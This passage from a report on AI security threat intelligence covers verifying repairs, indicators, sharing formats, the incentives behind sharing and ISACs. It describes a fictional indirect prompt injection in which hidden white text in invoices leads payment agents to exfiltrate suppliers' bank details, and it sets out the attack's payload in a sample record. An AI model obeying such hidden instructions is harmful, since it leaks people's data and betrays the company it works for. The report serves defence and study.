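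Proving that a repair has worked is difficult even for a single prompt. If the prompt fails in all 3,000 independent attempts after the repair, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. Even that rate could be enough for an attacker who makes many attempts. The test covers only that prompt, so the developer also needs to try reworded versions and let skilled attackers study the repaired system.

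Developers should keep the old version of the model for these tests. If an attack fails on both versions, the testers may have reproduced it incorrectly. If the developer has tried to remove a behaviour, testers could also train the repaired model a little further and see how quickly the behaviour returns. If it returns after a few examples, the repair had only hidden the behaviour, not removed it.

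## What should threat intelligence about AI systems contain?

After one company repairs a weakness, it can warn others that the same attack may still work on their systems. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of this kind as their second most important research need. Sending raw logs wouldn't help much, because they contain customers' private data and most entries have nothing to do with the attack. Someone first has to turn the logs into threat intelligence, which is analysed information about attackers, their methods and their targets that helps defenders act.

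### From observations to intelligence

Suppose a company uses an agent to check suppliers' invoices, and staff notice that the agent has sent bank details to an unknown website. Turning this observation into intelligence takes five steps.

1. Collection: staff save the invoice, the agent's tool calls and the website's address.
2. Analysis: they find hidden instructions in the invoice, search older invoices for similar text and work out what the attacker wanted.
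3. Confidence rating: they state how sure they are of each conclusion. They may be certain that the text was an attack but only suspect that one group sent all the invoices.
4. Distribution: they decide who may see each part, and send it in a form that other companies' software can read.
5. Feedback: recipients report false alarms and new examples, and the staff correct or withdraw anything that proves wrong.

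The website's address alone would be of little use to another company. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) recommends adding context, such as the address's role in the attack and when someone last saw it in use. The recipient can then decide whether to log, watch or block visits to the address.

Many collections of AI attacks lack basic labels. In a review cited by Krawczyk and colleagues, the security company HiddenLayer advised against using HackAPrompt, a set of 602,000 prompts, because it had no labels and covered few kinds of attack. The company did recommend a set of only 5,000 prompts that separates attacks from harmless text.

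### Why indicators expire sooner than methods

An indicator is an observable sign that an attack is coming, is under way or may already have succeeded. NIST's examples include a suspicious internet address, the fingerprint of a malicious file and the subject line of a malicious email. Tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs, describe the attacker's behaviour in increasing detail. In the invoice case, the tactic is to get data out of the company. The technique is to hide instructions in a document that the agent reads, and the procedure is to put white text in a PDF and have the agent send the data in a web request.

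Indicators go out of date sooner than TTPs because attackers can replace them easily. Changing one character in the invoice gives the file a new fingerprint, and registering another website costs little. Finding a different way to control the agent takes much more work. Security analysts use the "pyramid of pain" to rank indicators and TTPs by how hard they are for attackers to change, with file fingerprints at the bottom and TTPs at the top.

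The methods near the top are also harder for defenders to discover. In January 2023, according to Paine and colleagues, the public exchange AlienVault held about 5.5 million file fingerprints of one common type, but only about 27,000 families of malicious software and 631 attacker groups. Descriptions of methods are also less precise, because an agent that hasn't been hijacked may sometimes do what a hijacked one does, whereas a file fingerprint almost never matches a harmless file.

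Short-lived indicators are still worth sharing. British investigators and their industry partners compiled a list for APT33, a group that the security industry believes is state-sponsored. The list contained only nine file fingerprints and email subject lines, five internet addresses and seven domain names, yet Paine and colleagues consider it an effective tool against the group. Defenders can also search old logs for a new indicator to find break-ins they missed.

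### Which indicators exist for attacks on AI?

| Attack | Possible indicators | How an attacker can avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Linked accounts, shared payment methods, many variations of one prompt | Open new accounts or send requests through a reseller |
| Prompt injection | The injected text, the way it is hidden, the address that receives the data | Reword the text and register a new address |
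| Malicious or poisoned files | File fingerprint, name of the repository, addresses that the code contacts | Repackage the file under another name |
| Altered model | A fingerprint that differs from the publisher's, or weights that resemble a known bad model | Train the model further or round its weights |

Files are the easiest case because ordinary security tools already handle them. Krawczyk and colleagues list the fingerprints of four malicious model files from Hugging Face, the repositories that held them, and an internet address associated with them. They found few other documented cases, so checking downloads against such lists would give a company very little protection.

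Altered models are harder to recognise. A different fingerprint indicates a problem if the file is labelled as the publisher's original, but thousands of developers legitimately modify open-weight models, and each change produces a new fingerprint. Krawczyk and colleagues leave it to future work to determine which unusual outputs or updates would reveal tampering.

### Recognising an attack after someone rewords it

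Exact matching finds copied attacks, which are common on the public web, but misses reworded ones. A language model can produce thousands of versions of an instruction in minutes, which may all have the same effect on the agent.

**Similarity search.** Krawczyk and colleagues review methods that give similar items similar fingerprints. Fuzzy hashing, which comes from the study of malicious software, can recognise a file after someone has changed part of it. In deep hashing, a neural network turns features of a model or data set into a row of ones and zeros. A computer then compares two rows by counting the positions where they differ (the Hamming distance).

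Krawczyk and colleagues did not test these methods on AI models. One difficulty is that a backdoored model and a harmless one may both be slightly modified copies of the same original, so their weights would be similar. Researchers could hide backdoored models among many harmless ones derived from the same original and count the false matches.

For prompts, Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, describe a system that lets separate services within one company, such as an office assistant and a public chatbot, compare attacks without exchanging customers' text. When one service flags a prompt, software replaces names, account numbers and similar details with placeholders. A language model then converts the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system replaces each positive number with 1 and every other number with 0. Finally, it flips some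 of these bits at random. The chance of keeping a bit unchanged is

p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

where a smaller α (alpha) means more privacy and more noise. If α is 2, the system keeps about 88 per cent of the bits. Suppose two services receive the same prompt and each makes a 1,000-bit fingerprint. Because both add noise, their fingerprints will differ in about 210 places, compared with about 500 for unrelated prompts, so the match is easy to see. If α is 0.5, the same prompt produces about 470 differences, which is hard to tell from chance.

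Gill and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.94 for their system, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older kind of fingerprint. F1 combines the share of related attacks a method finds with the share of its matches that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. In a larger test, the system identified related attacks with 79.2 per cent accuracy. This was 93 per cent of its performance without the privacy steps, which implies about 85 per cent accuracy without them.

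The fingerprints can still reveal information about a prompt. The formula limits what a single bit reveals, but all the bits come from the same prompt, so together they reveal more. Someone who guesses the prompt can also check the guess by fingerprinting it and comparing the two. This is hard to prevent because the system is meant to recognise similar prompts. Researchers should test the system against people trying to recover prompts, and against attackers who word their injections to avoid a match.

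Defenders can also write behavioural signatures, which describe what the attack makes the agent do. In the invoice case, the agent opens other suppliers' records while checking one invoice and then contacts a website it has never used. An attacker can reword the hidden text without changing this sequence.

McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, similarly argues that analysts should label an attack by its intent, such as the tool or data it targets, and proposes seven fields for describing it. McHugh cites a study in which a structured list of techniques raised GPT-5's detection of jailbreaks from 65.9 to 78.0 per cent. That study used a different list, so nobody yet knows whether the seven fields improve detection or whether two analysts would fill them in the same way.

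### Existing catalogues, formats and forms

Several organisations have built parts of a system for sharing this information. The non-profit MITRE runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Two of its tactics are specific to AI, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. One is gaining access to a model, and the other is preparing an attack, for example by building a backdoor.

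ATLAS has grown quickly. It had 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The May 2026 data from MITRE (2026) contain 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques. EC-Council, a training organisation, counts 57 case studies. This growth partly reflects more work on the catalogue, so it doesn't show that attacks became more common. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). Users can filter techniques by the strength of the evidence. For example, the label "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research setting.

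Each case study shows how an attack unfolded. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which attackers spent seven months exploiting Ray, software for running AI workloads on many computers. Ray let outsiders submit jobs without checking that they were authorized. Security scans didn't check for the problem because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature. The attackers stole data and used victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost of almost $1 billion in computing.

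MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative collects incident reports that companies don't want to publish. Anyone can submit a report, and MITRE (2024) then considers the sender's organisation for a trusted group that receives anonymised data, which gives companies a reason to contribute. MITRE hasn't said in its announcements how many incidents people have submitted, so outsiders can't judge how much the group learns.

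The initiative bases its reports on STIX, a standard format for threat intelligence. STIX has separate entries for things like indicators, techniques and campaigns, and records how they are connected. TAXII is a standard way for computers to exchange these entries. Together they let one company's software send a reported malicious address to another's within seconds, but neither standard verifies that the address is malicious.

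The Traffic Light Protocol tells recipients how far they may pass information on. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, published by an international association of incident response teams, defines these labels:

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| AMBER | People who need it in the recipient's organisation or among its clients |
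| GREEN | The recipient's wider security community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The two amber labels are easy to confuse, and Paine and colleagues swap their meanings. The protocol also has no technical means of stopping a recipient from ignoring a label.

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) provides a voluntary checklist for reports. Its nine headings cover the incident, its detection, weaknesses in the system, the affected model, the victims, wider effects, repairs, the attacker and technical details. CISA wants contributors to include the hostile prompt and the model's reply, but accepts incomplete reports. The checklist works well for the invoice attack. It would be awkward to use for the Hugging Face break-in, where the "malicious actor" was a group of test agents that nobody had told to attack. The playbook also excludes broader AI safety topics.

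Public databases cover different things, so their totals aren't comparable. Krawczyk and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database had 1,366 incidents in March 2026, based on 5,499 reports. That total includes accidents, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) had 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports. One report describes a bias rather than an attack: a model judged otherwise identical neutral sentences differently depending on which country they named.

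### A sample record

The following fictional record describes the invoice attack as a larger campaign against three companies. The fields from carrier to return channel follow McHugh, and most of the others follow CISA's checklist.

| Field | Entry | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Hidden text in invoices makes payment agents send suppliers' bank details to an outside website | CLEAR |
| Dates | 3 to 24 November 2026 | GREEN |
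| Source | Logs from three companies | GREEN |
| Confidence | Confirmed as an attack; one group suspected; its identity unknown | GREEN |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection | CLEAR |
| Carrier | PDF invoice | CLEAR |
| Delivery | Email that the agent reads | CLEAR |
| Concealment | White text on a white page | CLEAR |
| Context break | A false statement that the invoice check is complete | GREEN |
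| Privilege | Access that the agent already had | GREEN |
| Payload | List the suppliers, then send their bank details | GREEN |
| Return channel | Web request containing the data | GREEN |
| Behavioural signature | During one invoice check, the agent opens other suppliers' records and contacts a new website | CLEAR |
| Short-lived indicators | Three website addresses and two file fingerprints; delete after 31 December unless seen again | GREEN |
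| Outcomes | Agents read 212 hostile invoices. They ignored 172, tried to obey 31 but met a network block, and sent data in 9 cases | GREEN |
| Total activity | The agents checked 48,000 invoices in the same period | GREEN |
| Full text and replies | Attached | AMBER |
| Harm | Bank details of 140 suppliers; moderate severity | AMBER |
| Model and settings | Exact version, standing instructions and tools | AMBER+STRICT |
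| Victims | Names of the companies and affected staff | RED |
| Repair | Let the agent contact only approved websites | CLEAR |

Attackers can read anything marked CLEAR, so the public fields should remain useful even when attackers know them. For example, a rule that limits the agent to approved websites still works if attackers know about it. The full text is more sensitive because another criminal could copy it, but developers need real examples to train filters. Marking the full text AMBER lets a security company share it with clients who need it without posting it online.

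The model's settings need more protection because they could help someone design the next attack. NIST warns that shared logs can also reveal a company's defences and prompt attackers to change their methods.

### What anonymity protects and destroys

Companies may stay silent if a report would embarrass them or expose their customers. CISA therefore anonymises the information it receives, combines it with other reports and adds context before passing it on. In the sample record, combining three companies' figures hides which of them lost data.

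Removing names may not be enough to hide which company a report describes. If only one large bank in a country uses a certain agent, a report about "a large bank" using that agent identifies it. Totals can also reveal one company's losses. If a report on three companies lists nine losses and a later version that omits one company lists two, readers can work out that the omitted company had seven.

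A coordinator could reduce this risk by publishing a finding only after at least five companies have reported it. But a new attack usually starts with one or two victims, so this rule would delay the earliest warnings. It might be better to publish the attack method immediately and wait for more reports before releasing figures or details about the victims.

Anonymising also removes evidence. Software that replaces every name with a placeholder would hide that an invoice mentioned a particular accountant, a detail that might suggest the attacker had inside knowledge. Many of the injections researchers found on GitHub addressed a specific agent, and removing the agent's name would make a tailored attack look general. Combining reports can hide the order of events and the links between accounts, which are often the best evidence of a distillation campaign.

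If a company and its software supplier both report the same incident anonymously, the coordinator may count it twice. The coordinator could give each contributor a secret code and keep the list of names separately. It could then remove duplicates, ask contributors questions and send them corrections, but the list would be a valuable target for thieves.

### What the records still lack

Most public sources count attacks without recording how many systems were exposed. If reported incidents rose from 50 to 100 while the number of agents tripled, the rate per agent would fall by a third. In the sample record, nine losses are about 4 per cent of the hostile invoices but only about 0.02 per cent of all invoices. Companies may not want to reveal how much they use AI, but they could give a range, such as 10,000 to 100,000 tasks a month.

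Records of near misses are also scarce. The agents in the sample record obeyed the attacker 40 times, but a network rule prevented 31 of the losses. A database of completed thefts would include only the other nine, so readers would greatly underestimate how easily the agents could be deceived. The AI Incident Database accepts near-harms, but one may occur without anyone outside the company knowing. MITRE already helps run a programme in which the aviation industry shares safety data to prevent accidents, and it describes its AI initiative as a similar service.

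Analysts also lack an agreed measure of severity. CISA's checklist has four levels of harm, from negligible to severe. Krawczyk and colleagues describe a seven-level scale that runs from normal operation to full control by the attacker. An attacker could completely control a test agent without hurting anyone, while one slightly wrong answer from a medical system could kill a patient, so a record should rate control and harm separately. To test whether the definitions are clear enough to rank incidents, researchers could have several teams rate the same 50 records and compare the results.

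## Who should share threat intelligence, and what holds them back?

Even a complete record of the invoice attack protects other companies only if someone shares it with them. The victims could send it to competitors, an industry centre or the government, or they could publish it. All of these options involve work and risk for the victims, mainly for other people's benefit.

### Why a company would rather receive than send

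Suppose five companies use similar payment agents, and each finds one new attack a month. Reporting an attack costs the sender $3,000 in staff time, legal advice and possible embarrassment. The report saves each of the other four companies $2,000, or $8,000 in total. The table gives the results in thousands of dollars.

| What happens | Monthly result for one company |
|---|---|
| All five share | Receives 8 and spends 3, so gains 5 |
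| It stays silent while the other four share | Gains 8 |
| It shares while the other four stay silent | Loses 3 |
| Nobody shares | 0 |

A company is better off by 3 if it stays silent, whatever the others do. But if all five stay silent for this reason, each gets nothing, when each would have gotten 5 if they had all shared.

In the model Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn present in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), sharing information lets companies reach the same level of security for less money. But unless something rewards sharing, each company breaks its agreement to share and relies on the others' security spending.

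In the model, companies that share intelligence spend less on their own security, so they can end up either safer or less safe. Suppose a company's own monitoring catches 60 attacks in 100, and other companies' reports help it catch half of the rest, for a total of 80. If the company then cuts its monitoring until it catches only 40, the total is 70, which is still better than 60 and cheaper. If its monitoring catches only 10, the total is 55, and the company was safer before it joined. Researchers therefore have to judge a sharing group by measuring its members' losses rather than counting reports.

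### Which incentives would work?

A sharing group can exclude members that contribute nothing. If the group always noticed when a member kept an attack to itself, a company would get 5 from sharing and 0 from staying silent, so it would share. If the group notices only with probability q, and then withholds everyone else's reports, silence is worth 8(1 − q) on average, and sharing is worth more only if q is above 3/8. Detection that reliable may be hard to achieve, because a silent company may have had nothing to report.

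Requiring one report a month wouldn't solve this, because a member could send a worthless report that costs 0.5 and still collect 8. Having recipients rate each report's usefulness would be better. Small companies that rarely find attacks could contribute money or staff time instead, since a strict reporting rule would exclude many of those that most need warnings.

Reciprocity can work without a formal rule if the same companies deal with one another for years. A company that stops sharing gains an extra 3 in the first month, then loses 5 every month once the others cut it off. Members also need to know who contributes. Denise Anderson, who runs the health industry's sharing centre, told a conference that banks in an early group didn't want their names on reports, which discouraged others from sharing. She said members shared more when they saw who was sharing (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).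 The group had also made sharing easier, so names may not explain all of the change. Still, a small group could show members one another's names and remove them before passing reports outside the group.

Legal protection lowers the cost of sharing but doesn't end free riding by itself. If the cost fell from 3 to 1, a company would still save 1 by staying silent. The lower cost would make exclusion more effective, though, because the group would need to catch only slightly more than one in eight silent members.

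A law can also fine companies that fail to report threats. If regulators catch 20% of these companies, the fine has to exceed 15 to outweigh a reporting cost of 3. Other companies benefit from a report only if the regulator passes the information on in time. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) therefore treats voluntary sharing and formal reporting as separate tools. The industry group warns that companies will share less with one another if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. Its members would have to obey reporting laws, so they have an interest in keeping those laws narrow.

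The warning is still plausible, and a duty to report known attacks could also discourage companies from looking for them. A sensible rule would require companies to report serious harm but keep reports of near misses voluntary and legally protected. In the fictional invoice case, reporting would be mandatory for the nine losses and voluntary for the 31 blocked attempts.

### Liability, antitrust and the 2015 Act

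A company that discloses an attack may face lawsuits from customers or questions from regulators. It may also worry about antitrust law if it discusses the attack with rivals. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

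Congress let the Act lapse at the end of September 2025 and has since revived it only for short periods. It extended the Act beyond 30 September 2026, but only to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Three dozen business groups have asked Congress to extend it for another ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*) and to include the extension in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

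Both parties support a long renewal of the law, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it. Paul wants the law to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Democrats won the Senate in November, so Paul will lose the chair in January 2027.

It is unclear how much the uncertainty has reduced sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. Because Congress kept reviving the protections, his experience doesn't show what would happen if they ended for good.

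Daniel also wants Congress to update the Act for AI. He believes its definitions arguably cover much of what companies need to share, but would like them to mention distillation attacks explicitly. Suppose three developers exchange lists of accounts they suspect of copying their models, and all three close those accounts. This may stop a theft, but an honest customer on one of the lists could accuse them of an illegal boycott. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), who directs the Frontier Model Forum, asks for clearer guidance on antitrust and export controls, and says guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He also wants companies to know when the public could obtain information they volunteer to an agency.

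Face-to-face discussion has lost some legal protection too. FDD's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) recounts that in March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismantled CIPAC, a council where government and industry discussed threats to essential services. CIPAC's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, lacks the liability protections that companies had valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said companies had relied on those protections to talk candidly about weaknesses.

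### Private sharing between competing developers

The companies that build leading models are often the only ones that can repair them, so they benefit most from learning about a working jailbreak. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share such information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories that members can share: weaknesses such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, threats such as likely attackers and their methods, and dangerous new abilities of the models. The Forum had already arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

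The agreement lets recipients use shared information only for safety and security, such as improving detection, testing models or preparing for incidents. This should make a company less afraid that a rival will use its report for commercial gain. The group is also small, with six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) that expect to deal with one another for years. Based on the earlier arithmetic, these conditions favor reciprocity.

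In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said its members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about security weaknesses (*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). By May it was reporting "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". But it gave no count of reports or repairs, and the full information-sharing agreement isn't public. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that outsiders can't tell whether or how members enforce it. The Forum could publish the number of useful reports and the average time to a repair without naming any company.

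The Forum's narrow membership is a bigger limitation. It has no Chinese members, and the thousands of companies that build products on other people's models are not members either. In February, the Forum planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies first.

Some members are also working together more closely. OpenAI revealed in September that it had been collaborating on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three hope to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). If other developers wanted the body's approval, it could require them to share threat intelligence.

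### How an ISAC works, and whether it reduces harm

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a membership organisation through which an industry shares threat intelligence. The US government began encouraging industries to form ISACs in 1998. The National Council of ISACs connects centres for different industries, including the IT-ISAC, a non-profit founded in 2000 for information technology companies.

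Suppose a bank belongs to an ISAC and its payment agent receives one of the hostile invoices.

1. The bank sends the ISAC a report and says whether other members may see its name.
2. The ISAC's analysts check the report, compare it with others and add advice.
3. They send an alert to members, along with indicators that members' security software can read.
4. Other banks search their logs and tell the analysts what they find. If the attack could affect other industries, the analysts warn those industries' ISACs and the government.

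An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) saves a bank from negotiating separately with hundreds of competitors, and it gives a small bank analysis that it couldn't afford alone. But the quality of the alerts matters more than their number. Three ISAC leaders said at a conference covered by Cybersecurity Dive that using AI to produce alerts could lower the quality of those alerts. One of them, Pam Lindemoen of the retail industry's ISAC, warned that members would stop trusting an ISAC whose alerts became noise.

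There is little evidence that ISACs reduce harm. Denise Anderson gave one example from 2012, when hackers linked to Iran were flooding US banks' websites with traffic and mistakenly attacked a small Midwestern bank with the same name as a large one. Members of the financial industry's ISAC sent staff to the small bank and helped it resume operations. Although the story comes from someone who leads an ISAC, it is good evidence that the ISAC helped one victim recover, but it doesn't show that shared intelligence prevents attacks.

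To test whether ISAC membership reduces losses, a study could offer free membership to small companies by lottery and compare the losses of those that won with those that didn't over several years. This would be more reliable than comparing existing members with non-members, because companies that join probably care more about security already. ISACs could also record how many members found each reported attack in their systems, and how many blocked it before it did any damage.

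### What happened to the US AI-ISAC?

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC so that essential industries could share information on threats to AI security. DHS was to establish it with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the White House's cyber director. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry.

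On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, said the plan for an AI information-sharing center was still "a pre-decisional memo" with several options. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that officials were trying to balance government and industry leadership and avoid duplicating existing groups. Andersen knew of no launch date, and the center seems not to have launched by early December.

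CISA, part of DHS, has meanwhile become weaker. By May it had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. In Axios's *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, an industry source said companies found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was also missing from public discussions of the new task force in November.

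The administration did set up another group in July. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes it as a way for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about software flaws that AI has found. The group could help a hospital patch its computers, but its announced purpose doesn't cover jailbreaks, poisoned models or hijacked agents.

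A private organisation already uses the name AI-ISAC. The International Association of Certified ISAOs (IACI) runs it from the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. An ISAO is an information-sharing organisation that doesn't have to serve a single industry. IACI announced the centre before the Action Plan and again in October 2025 (IACI's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025)). Membership is open to companies, government agencies, researchers and others, according to IACI's *New Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) Launches*. Neither announcement is evidence that the government's centre exists.

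### Does AI need a new centre?

The IT-ISAC opposes the government's plan, arguing in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that AI is one of many tools attackers use and that industries don't have separate ISACs for phishing or malicious software. Existing ISACs can consider AI alongside other threats and know what their own members need. The government can already send them any intelligence it has about AI threats. The IT-ISAC also has an AI group that meets monthly (IT-ISAC). In his June testimony, Meserole similarly argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions.

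Both organisations would benefit from remaining the main channels, but they are right about speed, because a new centre would have to hire analysts, write legal agreements and earn members' trust before it received much useful information.

However, the IT-ISAC's argument is mostly about AI as an attacker's tool. When AI is the target, analysts need to know about model versions, training data and agent permissions, and they need contacts at the companies that can repair the model. An ISAC for hospitals may know its sector well but have no way to get a working jailbreak to an engineer who can fix the model. The Frontier Model Forum has those contacts, but hospitals don't belong to it.

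The best first step might be a small team of AI specialists inside an existing ISAC, with a formal connection to the Forum. If the team received many useful reports that no other group handled, the case for a separate centre would be stronger. Another possible route is for the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report calling for this. ISACs usually serve critical infrastructure sectors, so the designation would give an AI centre a more natural place.

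### From government to developers

Intelligence agencies may know things that no company could discover, such as a foreign state's plan to recruit one of a developer's employees. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share classified threat intelligence with AI laboratories. But a detailed warning can expose its source. If only three people knew about the recruitment plan, the foreign state could quickly work out who had talked.

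Governments can give security clearances to a few people at each company, but those people may not be allowed to tell the engineers who have to act. An agency can also withhold its source and tell the company only what to do, such as examine certain accounts. The company then can't judge how reliable the warning is or what else to look for. Researchers could give several security teams the same invented warning with different amounts of detail, then measure how often each team finds the simulated intruder.

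*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre. A fusion centre combines information from different organisations so that analysts can see connections that no single organisation could see alone. Hersman argues that existing cyber arrangements won't cover the next dangers, particularly the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Government and industry have established ways to share threat information in computer security but not in biology. Other researchers have made similar proposals, including the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's "federal fusion point for AI risk information".

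Most of Hersman's examples concern people misusing AI, but the same centre could warn developers about states trying to steal model weights or defeat safeguards. A developer might see only a few strange accounts, while an intelligence agency knows who controls them.

Lack of trust would be a serious obstacle. On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of what the company called a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic restored access less than three weeks later. Hersman blames a lack of standard procedures and shared facts, and writes that trust between government and developers is now low. A company that had to withdraw two models over one jailbreak may hesitate to tell the government about another. A fusion centre would therefore need a clear rule on when regulators may use what companies tell it.

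Sharing has already worked in cases that required less secrecy. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Combined with a hijacking attack, the flaws let an intruder control the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI's testers had discovered the flaws themselves, so they had no secret source to protect.

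### Sharing lessons with everyone

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by NVIDIA, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the draft. Companies would report incidents and near misses confidentially, and SAFE would notify any affected organisations. Reviewers would examine everything involved, from the model and its tools to the staff and suppliers. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for anyone to use.

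This would help small companies that don't belong to a sharing group. It also suits failures that have no patch, such as an agent using access it shouldn't have had. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects the most valuable reports to be about near misses, which rarely become public.

SAFE is still a proposal, and its backers have asked the public to help develop it. The draft doesn't resolve the incentive problem. Anyone could read the published lessons without contributing, so SAFE can't reward contributors with exclusive access. It could offer them something else, such as free help investigating their own incidents. If that help were worth more than 3 to the company in the earlier example, sharing would be its better choice whatever the others did.

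Independence also matters because NVIDIA sells chips and releases its own models. The draft says no single vendor should control the findings. To put this into practice, SAFE would need rules on who chooses the reviewers and whether a company can delay publication of an embarrassing result.

### Britain, Europe and Asia

In 2013, the British government started CISP, an online exchange where companies and officials could discuss cyber threats in confidence. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models and tells their developers about weaknesses, much as CAISI does.

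The European Union relies more on legal duties. Under its NIS2 Directive, organisations in important industries must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The directive also requires member states to allow voluntary sharing. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the accompanying code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights. These deadlines get information to officials quickly, but other companies still depend on officials to pass it on.

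Japan's J-CSIP, founded in 2011, uses a government-backed agency as an intermediary. Members sign confidentiality agreements, and the agency removes identifying details and asks for the sender's approval before passing anything on. In Singapore, the financial industry's ISAC opened a regional centre with the country's central bank in 2017. Both could carry reports about hijacked AI agents, but their original purpose was ordinary computer security.

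Since 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report flaws to a government ministry within two days of learning about them. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that this rule might help explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. If so, mandatory reports could endanger other companies. Any country that requires reports of unrepaired AI weaknesses should therefore limit which agencies can see them.

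### Dividing one report between several routes

Suppose each recipient of a report has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the text of an attack. The chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent if a Frontier Model Forum member sends the report to the other five, and about 70 per cent if someone sends it to 120 organisations. Splitting the invoice report between the routes would reduce this risk.

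| Information | First recipients | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hidden text | Developers whose models it may deceive | They can reproduce the attack and repair the model |
| Website addresses and file fingerprints | ISAC members | Their software can block these before they expire |
| Signs that a state is responsible | Government | Its analysts can compare them with secret intelligence |
| General method and safer agent settings | Everyone | Many companies at risk belong to no sharing group |

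An annual exercise could test how well the routes for sharing warnings connect. The organisers would give one company a harmless new attack, then measure how long a usable warning took to reach the model's developer, a hospital in an ISAC and a small firm that belongs to no sharing group.

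## Where do research effort and money go now?

A shared warning protects a company only if somebody knows how to stop the attack, and for many attacks on AI nobody does yet. Governments, foundations and AI developers are paying researchers to find defenses. It is hard to tell whether this effort is going to the right problems, partly because companies publish little about their own work. Counting papers is one way to look for an imbalance.

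### More papers on attacks than on defences

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted the papers cited in 16 systematic reviews of AI security, most of them from leading security conferences. Zhang counted each paper once, even if several reviews cited it, and labelled it by its main contribution, excluding surveys, benchmarks and papers that fitted neither label. Zhang then added counts from further surveys on topics such as deepfakes and model stealing.

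| Group of papers | Attack | Defence | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited in the 16 reviews | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| – published at security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| – published at AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| – preprints and other venues | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |
| Cited in the further surveys, added together | 878 | 557 | 1.58 |

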